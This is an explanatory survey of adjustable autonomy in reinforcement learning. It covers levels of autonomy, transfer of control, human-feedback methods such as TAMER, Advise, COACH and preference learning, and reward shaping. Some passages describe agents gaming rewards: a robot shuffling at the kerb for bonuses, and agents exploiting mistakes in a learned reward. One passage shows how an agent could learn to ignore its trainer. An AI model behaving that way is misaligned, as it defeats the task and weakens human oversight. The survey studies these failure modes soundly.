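# Adjustable autonomy in reinforcement learning: how human feedback and reward shaping move control between people and agents

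## What adjustable autonomy means

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change how much an agent decides without a person, either during training or in use. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a software assistant. A delivery robot that drives itself along the pavement but passes control to a remote operator at a busy junction has adjustable autonomy, unlike one that can only drive itself.

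Adjustable autonomy developed in robotics and in research on teams of people and software agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A person can step in while the agent is acting, as a remote operator does, and can also shape the rewards and judgements from which it learns how to act.

### Reinforcement learning, and a robot at the kerb

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that the environment or a designer attaches to the result. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its *policy*, and training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, so each step of delay multiplies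 a reward by a *discount* factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts for about 7.7. What the agent learns to maximise is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward t steps from now, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes when the agent follows π.

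The *action value* of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The *value* of a state is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, so an action with a positive advantage is expected to do better than following the policy from that state.

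Consider a delivery robot that has come to a road. It has four options:

- cross, for a reward of +10 if the road is clear and −40 if it is not
- take a detour, for +4
- stop, for 0
- ask a person, at a cost c.

The robot's sensors are imperfect, so it has only a belief about the road, meaning a probability p that the road is clear. Usually p is 0.9. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, against 4 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. If p falls below 0.88, the detour is worth more than crossing, and below 0.8 stopping is also worth more than crossing. The errand ends with the choice, so the discount does not affect these values. If the policy is to cross whenever p is 0.9, the value of that state is 5, the advantage of the detour is −1 and the advantage of stopping is −5.

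The value of asking depends on c and on whether the person can see the road better than the robot can. The 10, the −40, the 4 and the 0 make up the *task reward*, which measures how the delivery is going, while c stands for the person's time and attention. The task reward and terms like c together form the agent's *objective*, the total that training maximises. Whoever sets c has a good deal of influence over how often the robot consults a person.

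### From the office to the road

The term "adjustable autonomy" came into use in the late 1990s. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, describes a 1999 symposium, *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, that brought the early contributors together. The symposium's chairs defined the term as dynamically adjusting an agent's level of autonomy depending on the situation, and their definition allowed either the person or the agent to start the adjustment. Early applications included space missions and urban search and rescue, where a robot might lose its link to the operator and have to carry on alone.

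*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes an instructive early example, the Electric Elves, a team of software agents that served a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each researcher had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, volunteer the user for a presentation or order lunch. Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended. It could ask, but it could not interrupt the user constantly, and the user might not answer. Scerri and colleagues saw the central problem of the field as deciding whether and when to transfer control in such conditions. Handing a decision to the person may improve it, but doing so also takes up the person's attention and, in a team, can leave everyone else waiting.

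In their first attempt, the agent had to commit either to deciding alone or to handing over control and waiting, and they reported that this failed dramatically. They replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences in which control can pass back and forth. To select a strategy, they used a Markov decision process, the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning is also based on. When they raised the penalty for transferring control in their experiments, the agent made more decisions alone, as we would expect the delivery robot to do if c increased.

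Newer assistants face the same problem as Friday. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a personal assistant built on a language model, with access to its user's calendar and email. The assistant may reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting. It becomes useless if it asks for confirmation too often, and violates the user's expectations if it asks too rarely. Mirsky and colleagues point out that adjustable autonomy research has long studied how an agent should decide when to act, ask, wait, refuse or transfer control.

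### Neighbouring ideas

Researchers use the terminology inconsistently. Reinmund and colleagues, who prefer *variable autonomy*, found *adaptive*, *sliding*, *dynamic* and *adjustable* autonomy in the literature. Some authors define different terms similarly, and others don't define their terms. A few distinctions are still worth keeping.

In full automation, the agent makes every decision. An adjustable system may run this way most of the time, but someone or something can still change that. For example, a delivery robot that crosses a hundred roads unaided is fully automatic during those crossings, and its autonomy is adjustable if the operator can still take over at the next one.

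*Shared control* covers any arrangement in which a person and an agent both influence the system's actions. The term was once narrower. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) used it only when person and computer are active at the same time, and spoke of *trading* control when they take turns. Many later writers group both under one term. For example, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, list switching between person and machine as one scheme of shared autonomy and mixing their commands as another.

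That mixing is *blending*. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula, a weighted sum of the two commands:

$$u_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

With α at 0 the person has full control, and with α at 1 the machine has it. If α is fixed between these values, the person and agent share control, but the agent's autonomy doesn't change. Blending becomes a way to adjust autonomy when α varies, for instance with the system's confidence about what the person is trying to do. It suits a robotic arm that helps a patient reach for a cup, but not the robot at the kerb. If the robot's command is to drive at one metre per second and the operator's is to stay put, an α of 0.5 makes the robot roll into the road at half a metre per second, which matches neither command.

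*Mixed initiative* means that either the operator or the robot may open an exchange or propose a change, as when the operator takes the controls or the robot offers them. Adjustable autonomy does not require this. If a robot has a dial that sets its autonomy and only the operator can turn it, the robot's autonomy is adjustable even though the robot cannot initiate a change.

### The ten-level scale

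Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation are the best-known way of grading autonomy. The scale predates the term "adjustable autonomy" and has shaped most later work. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reproduce it in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* with a later grouping by O'Neill and colleagues, shown here in the right-hand column.

| Level | What the computer does | Autonomy of the agent |
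|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | None |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | None |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | None |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Partial |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Partial |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | High |
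| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | High |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | High |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | High |

A *level of autonomy* is thus a named setting that specifies what the person must or may do before or while the agent acts. At level 5, the delivery robot waits at the kerb until the operator approves the crossing. At level 6, it announces that it will cross in five seconds, then crosses unless the operator objects. In practice, level 6 gives the operator more control than level 7 only if the operator is at the desk to read the announcement. Otherwise, it only delays the crossing by five seconds.

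Engineers and standards bodies readily adopted the idea of levels. Driving automation is graded from 0 to 5, and Gao and colleagues rank AI agents, including those built on language models, from L0 to L5 by capability. In 2020, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues proposed competence-aware systems, which learn from experience how much to act on their own in a given situation.

The scale has also drawn persistent criticism, including that a single number hides too much. Reinmund and colleagues recount that, some two decades after the original scale, Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under this division, the delivery robot could be at the top of the scale for reading its sensors and at level 5 for deciding to cross.

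A deeper objection is to the trade-off built into the scale, in which every gain for the machine is a loss for the person. Bradshaw and colleagues, whom Reinmund and colleagues cite, deny that more autonomy must mean less need for human control, since new machinery tends to create demanding new work for its operators. Shneiderman proposes separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that a system can be high on both. The objection has force, because an operator with a clear video feed, a reliable brake and time to use it has more control over a highly automatic robot than one who clicks "approve" forty times an hour without looking. Still, the scale is useful shorthand for one matter, what must happen between the agent's choice and its action.

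### Actions, goals and the right to stop

The ten levels combine several questions that are better treated separately. Levels 1 to 5 differ mostly in who chooses the action. Level 6 adds a right to stop the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards. None of the levels covers who set the penalty for a collision at 40.

Most people use "autonomy" to mean the choice of actions. This choice can move between the robot and the operator, and each move is called a *transfer of control*.

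Changing the goal can change the robot's behavior without transferring control. Suppose the delivery company raises the penalty for an unsafe crossing from 40 to 60. With p still at 0.9, crossing is now worth 9 − 6 = 3, so the robot takes the detour, but it still selects every action itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent, so the question is usually which people set the goal: the designer who wrote the numbers, the trainer who graded the attempts or the user who wants the parcel. Gao and colleagues recommend, as a design principle, that even agents able to modify their operational goals should leave fundamental goals and final decisions to people, though nothing in the mathematics guarantees this.

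A person may also have the right to stop the agent. A person *overrides* the agent by blocking or replacing an action it has chosen, and an override is a *takeover* if the person then controls the system for one or more steps. Scerri and colleagues report that some users of the Electric Elves wanted to ensure they had control in particular circumstances, so the designers added safety constraints that let users forbid or require certain actions. These constraints left daily decisions to Friday and did not change its objective. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that a present-day assistant may consider how its behaviour affects what people will delegate to it later, but should not gain autonomy at the expense of the limits its user has chosen.

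These powers can sit with different people. The operator who approves each crossing may have had no say in the −40 and may have no means of halting a robot that is already in the road. (Halting it there might in any case be the worst available choice. The reward of 0 for stopping assumes that the robot is still at the kerb.)

### Training and use

Older definitions of adjustable autonomy cover only systems in operation. Reinmund and colleagues, for instance, define variable autonomy as a strategy in which a robot's level of autonomy varies "during operation in response to changes in context". Such definitions are enough for a machine whose engineers wrote its behaviour in advance. But a learning agent also changes during training, and a person who helps train it has a more lasting influence than one who steps in later.

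Suppose an operator stops a robot from crossing a road on a foggy morning. If the robot has finished learning, the override changes only that action, and the robot will try to cross again on the next foggy morning if it has the same belief about the road. If the robot is still learning and the block enters its data as a penalty, the override can change the policy and therefore affect every later crossing in similar fog, including those the operator never sees.

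The boundary between training and use is not always sharp, because records of use can become training data. *Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024) proposes this for robots that switch between human and automatic control. The states in which an operator took over could mark regions that the robot should treat as unsafe, and the actions that then succeeded could earn higher rewards in later runs. It is a position paper without experiments, so it does not test the idea. But it shows why training and use belong under one definition, because an operator's takeover can both determine who controls the robot at that moment and change how much the robot later decides alone.

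### Two hard cases

One natural measure of adjustable autonomy is the *intervention rate*, the share of steps or episodes in which a person overrides the agent. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the agent has high autonomy, or that it has earned that autonomy.

Two delivery robots can have the same intervention rate of 1 per cent but differ in safety. The first attempts to cross whenever p is 0.9, and its beliefs are accurate, so one attempt in ten is unsafe. Its operator watches a tenth of the attempts and blocks every unsafe one among them. The second robot has better sensors and makes one unsafe attempt in a hundred. Its operator watches every attempt and blocks every unsafe one. Both operators therefore block 1 per cent of attempts, but the first robot still drives into an occupied road in 9 per cent of its attempts, while the second never does. If a blocked crossing counts as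 a stop, worth 0, the first robot averages a reward of 5.4 per attempt and the second 9.9.

The two arrangements also differ in autonomy. The less competent robot has more of it, because it acts unwatched nine times out of ten, while a person is always in a position to stop the better robot from crossing. The intervention rate is the product of how often the robot errs and how often someone is watching, so neither can be worked out from the rate alone. A nervous operator who blocks safe crossings would distort the rate further by raising it.

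A low intervention rate may be misleading because overseers can stop paying attention. Endsley, quoted by Reinmund and colleagues, describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Neither remark includes a measured intervention rate or proves that a particular quiet operator has stopped watching, but both undermine the assumption that operators who don't intervene approve of what the agent is doing.

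The other hard case is an agent that people shaped closely and then left alone. A trainer might grade every crossing the robot makes for three months, until it crosses only when the trainer would. The company then sends it out at night with no operator on duty. Its intervention rate is zero and it is at or near the top of the ten-level scale, yet people decided what counts as a good crossing and shaped all of its habits.

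Beer and colleagues, whose definition of robot autonomy Reinmund and colleagues adopt, allow for a goal "either given to or created by the robot". By that definition, the night robot has a great deal of autonomy over its actions and none over its goal. It could be said to have no autonomy at all, because the trainer has in effect made its decisions in advance. But every agent in ordinary reinforcement learning gets its reward from outside, so the same reasoning would deny autonomy to all of them, however freely they moved.

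The robot's autonomy is *adjustable* if the company can still call the robot back, lower its level of autonomy or resume its training. Otherwise its autonomy is high but not adjustable, even after three months of careful grading. The intervention rate could be zero in both cases, so a rate of zero can't show whether the autonomy is adjustable.

The intervention rate alone therefore does not measure autonomy. To interpret it, a reader needs to know at least how many of the agent's steps a person could have overridden, how many mistakes no one stopped, and who could still change the objective.

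## Human feedback as a training signal

A trainer who watches the delivery robot and presses a button for "good" or "bad" gives it *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of what it did. One press carries little information. If the trainer presses "good" when the robot turns from the kerb and takes the detour, they may mean that the detour was the best choice, better than what the robot usually does, or merely acceptable. Designers must choose a meaning before a learning algorithm can use the press, and their choice affects how much the robot later decides for itself.

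Four interpretations of human feedback have shaped the field. In TAMER, a button press is a sample of the trainer's approval, which the agent learns to predict and then tries to obtain. In Advise, a press is a judgement that the action was right. In COACH, it measures how the action compares with the agent's current behaviour. In preference learning, the trainer instead chooses between two short clips, and the method derives a reward from many such choices.

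### TAMER: predicting approval

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) dates from 2008. Its developers contrast it with learning from task reward in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010). A chess program may receive no reward until the game ends, and must then work out which of its moves contributed to the result. A person watching the game already has an idea of where each move leads, so their judgement of a move accounts for its later consequences.

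A TAMER agent therefore learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. Each press becomes a labelled example for ordinary supervised learning. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

The agent considers only the trainer's next judgement, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken later consequences into account. This also avoids repetitive cycles. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier findings that agents often fall into such cycles when they add up human praise like any other reward. For example, a delivery robot praised for approaching the kerb carefully could repeatedly back away and approach it again to earn more praise.

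Suppose the trainer has praised detours and scolded crossings, so that Ĥ is +0.8 for the detour and −0.5 for crossing. The robot takes the detour, and would do so even if crossing earned an average task reward of 9, because its objective does not include the task reward. The robot still has to generalise to roads the trainer has never judged. It can do this with nobody watching, but it has no basis for disagreeing with the trainer.

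Early tests used Tetris and mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock between two hills to build up speed. Agents trained by people did far better in the first sessions than agents that learned only from task reward, but with more practice many of the reward-trained agents overtook them. Knox and Stone note that human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

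The early versions used simple models that could not handle raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a two-part neural network. An encoder, trained in advance without human input, compresses the two latest screens of a video game from 51,200 numbers to 100. A small network with one output for each action then predicts the trainer's feedback, and only this part learns from the trainer. The agent also stores all the feedback and learns from it repeatedly.

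Nine people each spent 15 minutes using Deep TAMER to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and typically gave about 1,000 feedback signals. They had first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended with an agent that bowled better than they did. Agents trained with the original TAMER, or with either of two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

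The result suggests that people can teach a skill they lack, as long as they can recognise it. Bowling suits this kind of teaching because anyone can see how many pins have fallen. However, beating a trainer who has played two games is a modest achievement, and bowling was the only game tested.

### Passing control back to the agent

If a task reward is available, an agent can rely on the trainer early and on its own experience later. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of doing this, and *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) examines the four most successful. In each, the task reward alone defines good behaviour, and Ĥ only guides the agent. A weight β sets how strongly it does so. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the action value.

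| Method | Rule | What the trainer's model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward |
| Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) for choosing and for learning | The choice and the learned values |
| Action biasing | Use Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) for choosing only | The choice |
| Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action Ĥ favours; otherwise choose as usual | Who makes the choice |

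The robot at the kerb shows how β moves control. The robot's own estimates are 5 for crossing and 4 for the detour. Let Ĥ be −1 for crossing and +1 for the detour. Under action biasing, the robot compares 5 − β with 4 + β, so it takes the detour as long as β is above 0.5. Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode. If β starts at 2 and each errand is an episode, β falls below 0.5 after 69 errands, and the robot starts to cross even though the trainer still disapproves.

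Under control sharing, β is the probability that the trainer's model selects the action. If β starts at 1 and falls at the same rate, it reaches 0.5 after about 34 episodes and 0.13 after 100. Such a schedule transfers control to the agent whether or not the agent has learned enough to use it well.

Reward shaping could produce the same detours at first, but it would distort what the robot learns. With β at 2, the robot would come to value crossing at 3 and the detour at 6, and would have to correct both estimates as β fell. Action biasing leaves them at 5 and 4. (Potential-based shaping, a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged, was also among the original eight methods and made little difference.)

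Action biasing and control sharing, the two methods that affect only the choice of action, performed best in the experiments. In 2010, Knox and Stone took models from two of 19 trainers, one typical and one the best, and used them to guide a learner through 500 episodes of mountain car. With both models, action biasing earned the most total reward, followed by control sharing. In 2012, Knox and Stone added cart pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Both methods again outperformed the unaided learner and the trainer's model alone. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight they tested.

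They also replaced the fixed schedule, so that a trainer could step in at any time. The weight then depends on how recently the trainer has given feedback in similar situations:

$$\beta = c \, \frac{e \cdot f}{\lVert f \rVert_1}$$

f is a list of features describing the present situation, each between 0 and 1, and e holds a trace for each feature. A trace rises towards 1 while the trainer is teaching in situations with that feature, and decays when the teaching stops. The constant c sets the maximum weight. Under control sharing with c at 1, the trainer's model selects nine actions in ten when the overlap between present and recently trained situations is 0.9, and one in twenty when it is 0.05.

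The agent's autonomy can therefore differ between situations. Feedback given on foggy mornings would restrict the delivery robot in fog but not on clear afternoons. But the robot also regains control if the trainer is on holiday, because the traces decay in the same way no matter why the feedback stopped.

The evidence for this version is thin because one of the researchers did all the training, and each condition had only three runs, too few to establish statistical significance. Agents in every condition still did better than the unaided learner. Training helped more when it began at the start, but it also helped agents that had already learned something on their own.

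### Advise: counting votes

A suitable β depends on the task and on the scale of the rewards, so designers usually have to find it by trial and error. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed an alternative, Advise, with a single setting that describes the trainer. The *consistency* C is the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is

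$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C at 0.8 and two more positive than negative labels, the value is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C at 0.55, the same surplus gives only 0.60, and reaching 0.94 takes a surplus of 14. With C at 0.5, any number of labels provides no information.

Advise then assumes that the trainer has one best action in mind, so that votes for one action count against the others. This yields a policy based on feedback alone, π_F. The agent's own experience yields another, π_R, which gives the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

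$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_R(a) \times \pi_F(a)$$

Suppose the robot is choosing only between crossing and the detour, and the detour has a surplus of two votes, with C at 0.8. The votes then favour the detour by 16 to 1. If the robot's own experience gives crossing a probability of 0.7, the combined policy takes the detour 87 per cent of the time. If further experience raises this probability to 0.99, the combined policy crosses 86 per cent of the time. The votes keep their full weight, and control passes to the robot without a schedule because its own evidence has become stronger.

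Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated teacher so they could vary how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. They scored each method relative to the same learner without feedback, whose score was set at 0. When the teacher labelled every step correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man, against 0.58 for action biasing, 0.54 for reward shaping and 0.34 for control sharing.

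With half the steps labelled and 80 per cent of the labels correct, Advise scored highest on Frogger, at 0.22, but on Pac-Man its 0.13 was below action biasing's 0.25. Its main advantage was that it seldom did harm. In one of the harsher conditions on Pac-Man, control sharing fell to −2.87 while Advise stayed at −0.01.

In these tests, Advise normally used the true value of C, which nobody would know for a real trainer. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80 per cent of the time, the feedback was almost useless. Setting C to 1 helped in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating it can lead to a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare.

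The formula also treats errors as independent, but a trainer who misjudges a junction once is likely to misjudge it again. With C at 0.8, five votes for the same wrong action give it a calculated probability of more than 99.9 per cent of being right.

### COACH: judging against current behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's judgement of an action depends only on the action and the situation. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant was asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through green cells, and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog to perform badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and to take the same passable route for everyone in the third.

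Everyone saw the same first step in that third round. On average, people praised it when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it when it did not. The average rating was +9.8 among people whose dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. Individual ratings varied widely, and the last two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

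This pattern resembles the advantage of an action, which measures how much better or worse the action is than following the current policy. At the kerb, the detour has an advantage of −1 for a robot that always crosses, but +4 for one that always stops. A sensible trainer could scold the first robot for a detour and praise the second. The advantage also shrinks towards 0 as an agent adopts an action, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue would also reduce feedback, so a decline alone does not show that feedback follows the advantage.

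COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The numbers θ determine the policy, f is the feedback and α sets the size of each change. The gradient ∇π is the direction that moves θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving more feedback.

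In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts a human trainer in the critic's place, with no model of the trainer and no separate reward. Training therefore needs no formal end, and the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback as the agent improves, then resume if something goes wrong. Where the trainer gives no correction, the agent continues to follow its current policy.

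MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled TurtleBot robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that required combining earlier lessons. In one test, they used a burst of rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay near the ball. When it later stayed correctly and received a single, smaller reward, it drove off, because that reward had lowered the predicted approval for staying below that for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching techniques that COACH was built to exploit, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

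MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback matches the advantage. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform suboptimally whether people give feedback as a reward, as a judgement on the policy or as an advantage. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

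### Preference learning: a reward from comparisons

All these methods need a person to watch the agent while it learns, which is impractical if learning takes thousands of hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward for each step that would explain the answers. If the predicted rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

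$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If a clip of the robot taking the detour has a total reward of 3 and a clip of it darting across the road has a total of 1, the model predicts that people will choose the detour 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more of the predicted reward. In the second, the system selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to people to compare. In the third, the reward network learns from their answers. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and picked the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, though this made the results worse on some tasks.

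"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on simulated robots and Atari games, using comparisons made by contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each robotics task used 700 comparisons. The agents learned most of the tasks without access to the real reward, although people had judged less than 1 per cent of their behaviour. On a few tasks they did better than agents trained on the real reward, possibly because people also rewarded partial progress. With about an hour of feedback, agents also learned behaviours that had no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip.

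Preference learning and TAMER both fit a function to human judgements, but preference learning leaves much more to the agent. At each step, a TAMER agent takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of. An agent trained on preferences maximises the predicted reward over time, so it may find a route to a good outcome that nobody has demonstrated or judged. It may also exploit mistakes in the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues found that it helped to keep collecting comparisons during training, so that people could see and reject what the agent had begun to do.

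Comparisons have since become the standard form of feedback for fine-tuning language models. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider them a very limited way for people to express what they want. Drawing on a survey of 141 papers, they classify feedback along nine dimensions and propose seven measures of its quality. They offer a framework for designing systems that learn from human feedback, but do not test the methods against one another. In one of their examples, the owners of a household robot might want to show it where things go or comment on what it is doing, as well as rank its attempts.

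### Late and mistaken feedback

People respond late, and they are sometimes wrong. The four methods deal with this in different ways.

| Method | Delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Spreads each judgement over recent actions | Averages them into the prediction |
| Advise | Applies each label to the action just taken | Discounts every label according to C |
| COACH | Shifts feedback back by a fixed number of steps, then spreads it over earlier ones | Makes no allowance; later feedback must undo them |
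| Preference learning | Avoids the problem, since people judge recorded clips | Assumes a 10 per cent chance of a random answer |

A person typically takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took between six and 24 actions in that time. Trainers may also wait to see how things turn out. In the Bowling experiment, they often gave feedback two to four seconds after the relevant throw, because they were watching the pins. Warnell and colleagues handled this by weighting each error in the prediction:

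$$\text{loss} = w \, \big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Here h is the feedback, and w is the probability that it refers to a given action, based on the time between them. In a comparison of nine trainers with eight, spreading the probability evenly over delays of roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds worked better than concentrating it on shorter delays. But at 20 steps per second, this applied each piece of feedback equally to about 76 steps, most of which had nothing to do with it.

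On the TurtleBot, COACH applied feedback to the action taken six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds, and gave less credit to older actions. For ordinary feedback, the credit halved in under half a second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence of actions at once. Badly timed feedback can teach the opposite of what the trainer meant. For example, a trainer who presses "bad" three seconds after the delivery robot has stepped into the road may punish it for hurrying back to the kerb.

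Errors can also reverse the ranking of methods. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested Knox and Stone's four methods with simulated teachers. On cart pole, when the teacher was right only half the time, all four did poorly and control sharing never settled on a policy. Action biasing and control sharing, the best methods in the earlier experiments, did far worse than the other two when errors were common, because a mistaken judgement affects the agent's choice directly. With reward shaping and Q augmentation, even a few errors did considerable damage when Yu and colleagues gave each judgement ten times the weight.

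Yu and colleagues therefore let the agent choose among the methods. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random, favouring those that have earned more task reward. After the episode, it updates its estimate for that method and for any others that would probably have chosen the same actions.

Ten volunteers each trained agents five times, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and gave feedback on about 1 per cent of steps. On Pac-Man, the adaptive agent did better than any single method. It used action biasing most often while learning, and used all four methods about equally by the end. On cart pole, the single methods were only slightly better than learning without help. The software slowed the games down and repeated a volunteer's last instruction automatically, so the volunteers had an easier job than most trainers would.

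People also trained agents better than the simulated teacher did, even though its feedback came from an optimal policy. The simulated teacher marked all but one way of winning at Pac-Man as wrong, whereas people accepted several. A simulated teacher can therefore be a poor guide to how a method will work with people, which is a reason for caution about the Advise results too.

The adaptive method also gives the agent autonomy over how it uses advice. In a robustness test, Yu and colleagues added ordinary learning without feedback to the agent's options and then made the four feedback methods give wrong guidance. The agent detected the change through its task reward and adapted. This protects the agent from a bad trainer, but only if the task reward is right. If the delivery robot's reward counted only parcels, and the trainer was scolding it for frightening pedestrians, the same mechanism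 could teach it to ignore the trainer.

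## Reward shaping and the choices it leaves to the agent

Reward shaping guides learning by adding an extra reward to the task reward. A delivery robot that earns nothing until it has crossed a road may take a long time to discover that going to the kerb is useful, and a small bonus for getting there can shorten the search. The robot then trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added reward, but the company that runs it still judges it by R alone.

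*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) defines shaping as changing the reward to improve learning without altering the best policy. Many added rewards do alter the best policy, so the people who add them change what the agent is trying to achieve, often without meaning to.

### A bonus at the kerb

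Suppose the company pays the robot a bonus of 1 each time it arrives at the kerb. A robot that steps back and returns earns the bonus again. With γ at 0.95 and two steps to a round trip, the bonuses counted from the moment of an arrival add up to

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0975} \approx 10.3$$

A robot already at the kerb must step back before it can arrive again, so for this robot the loop is worth 0.95 times as much, or about 9.7. At the usual p of 0.9, crossing is worth 5 and the detour 4. A robot that maximises its total reward will therefore shuffle back and forth indefinitely, and the parcel will never arrive. (If the road were certain to be clear, crossing would be worth 10 and would narrowly win. A bonus of 1.03 would be enough to reverse that.)

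An agent can learn to collect shaping rewards without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simpler example. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back give a net reward of 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat them for ever.

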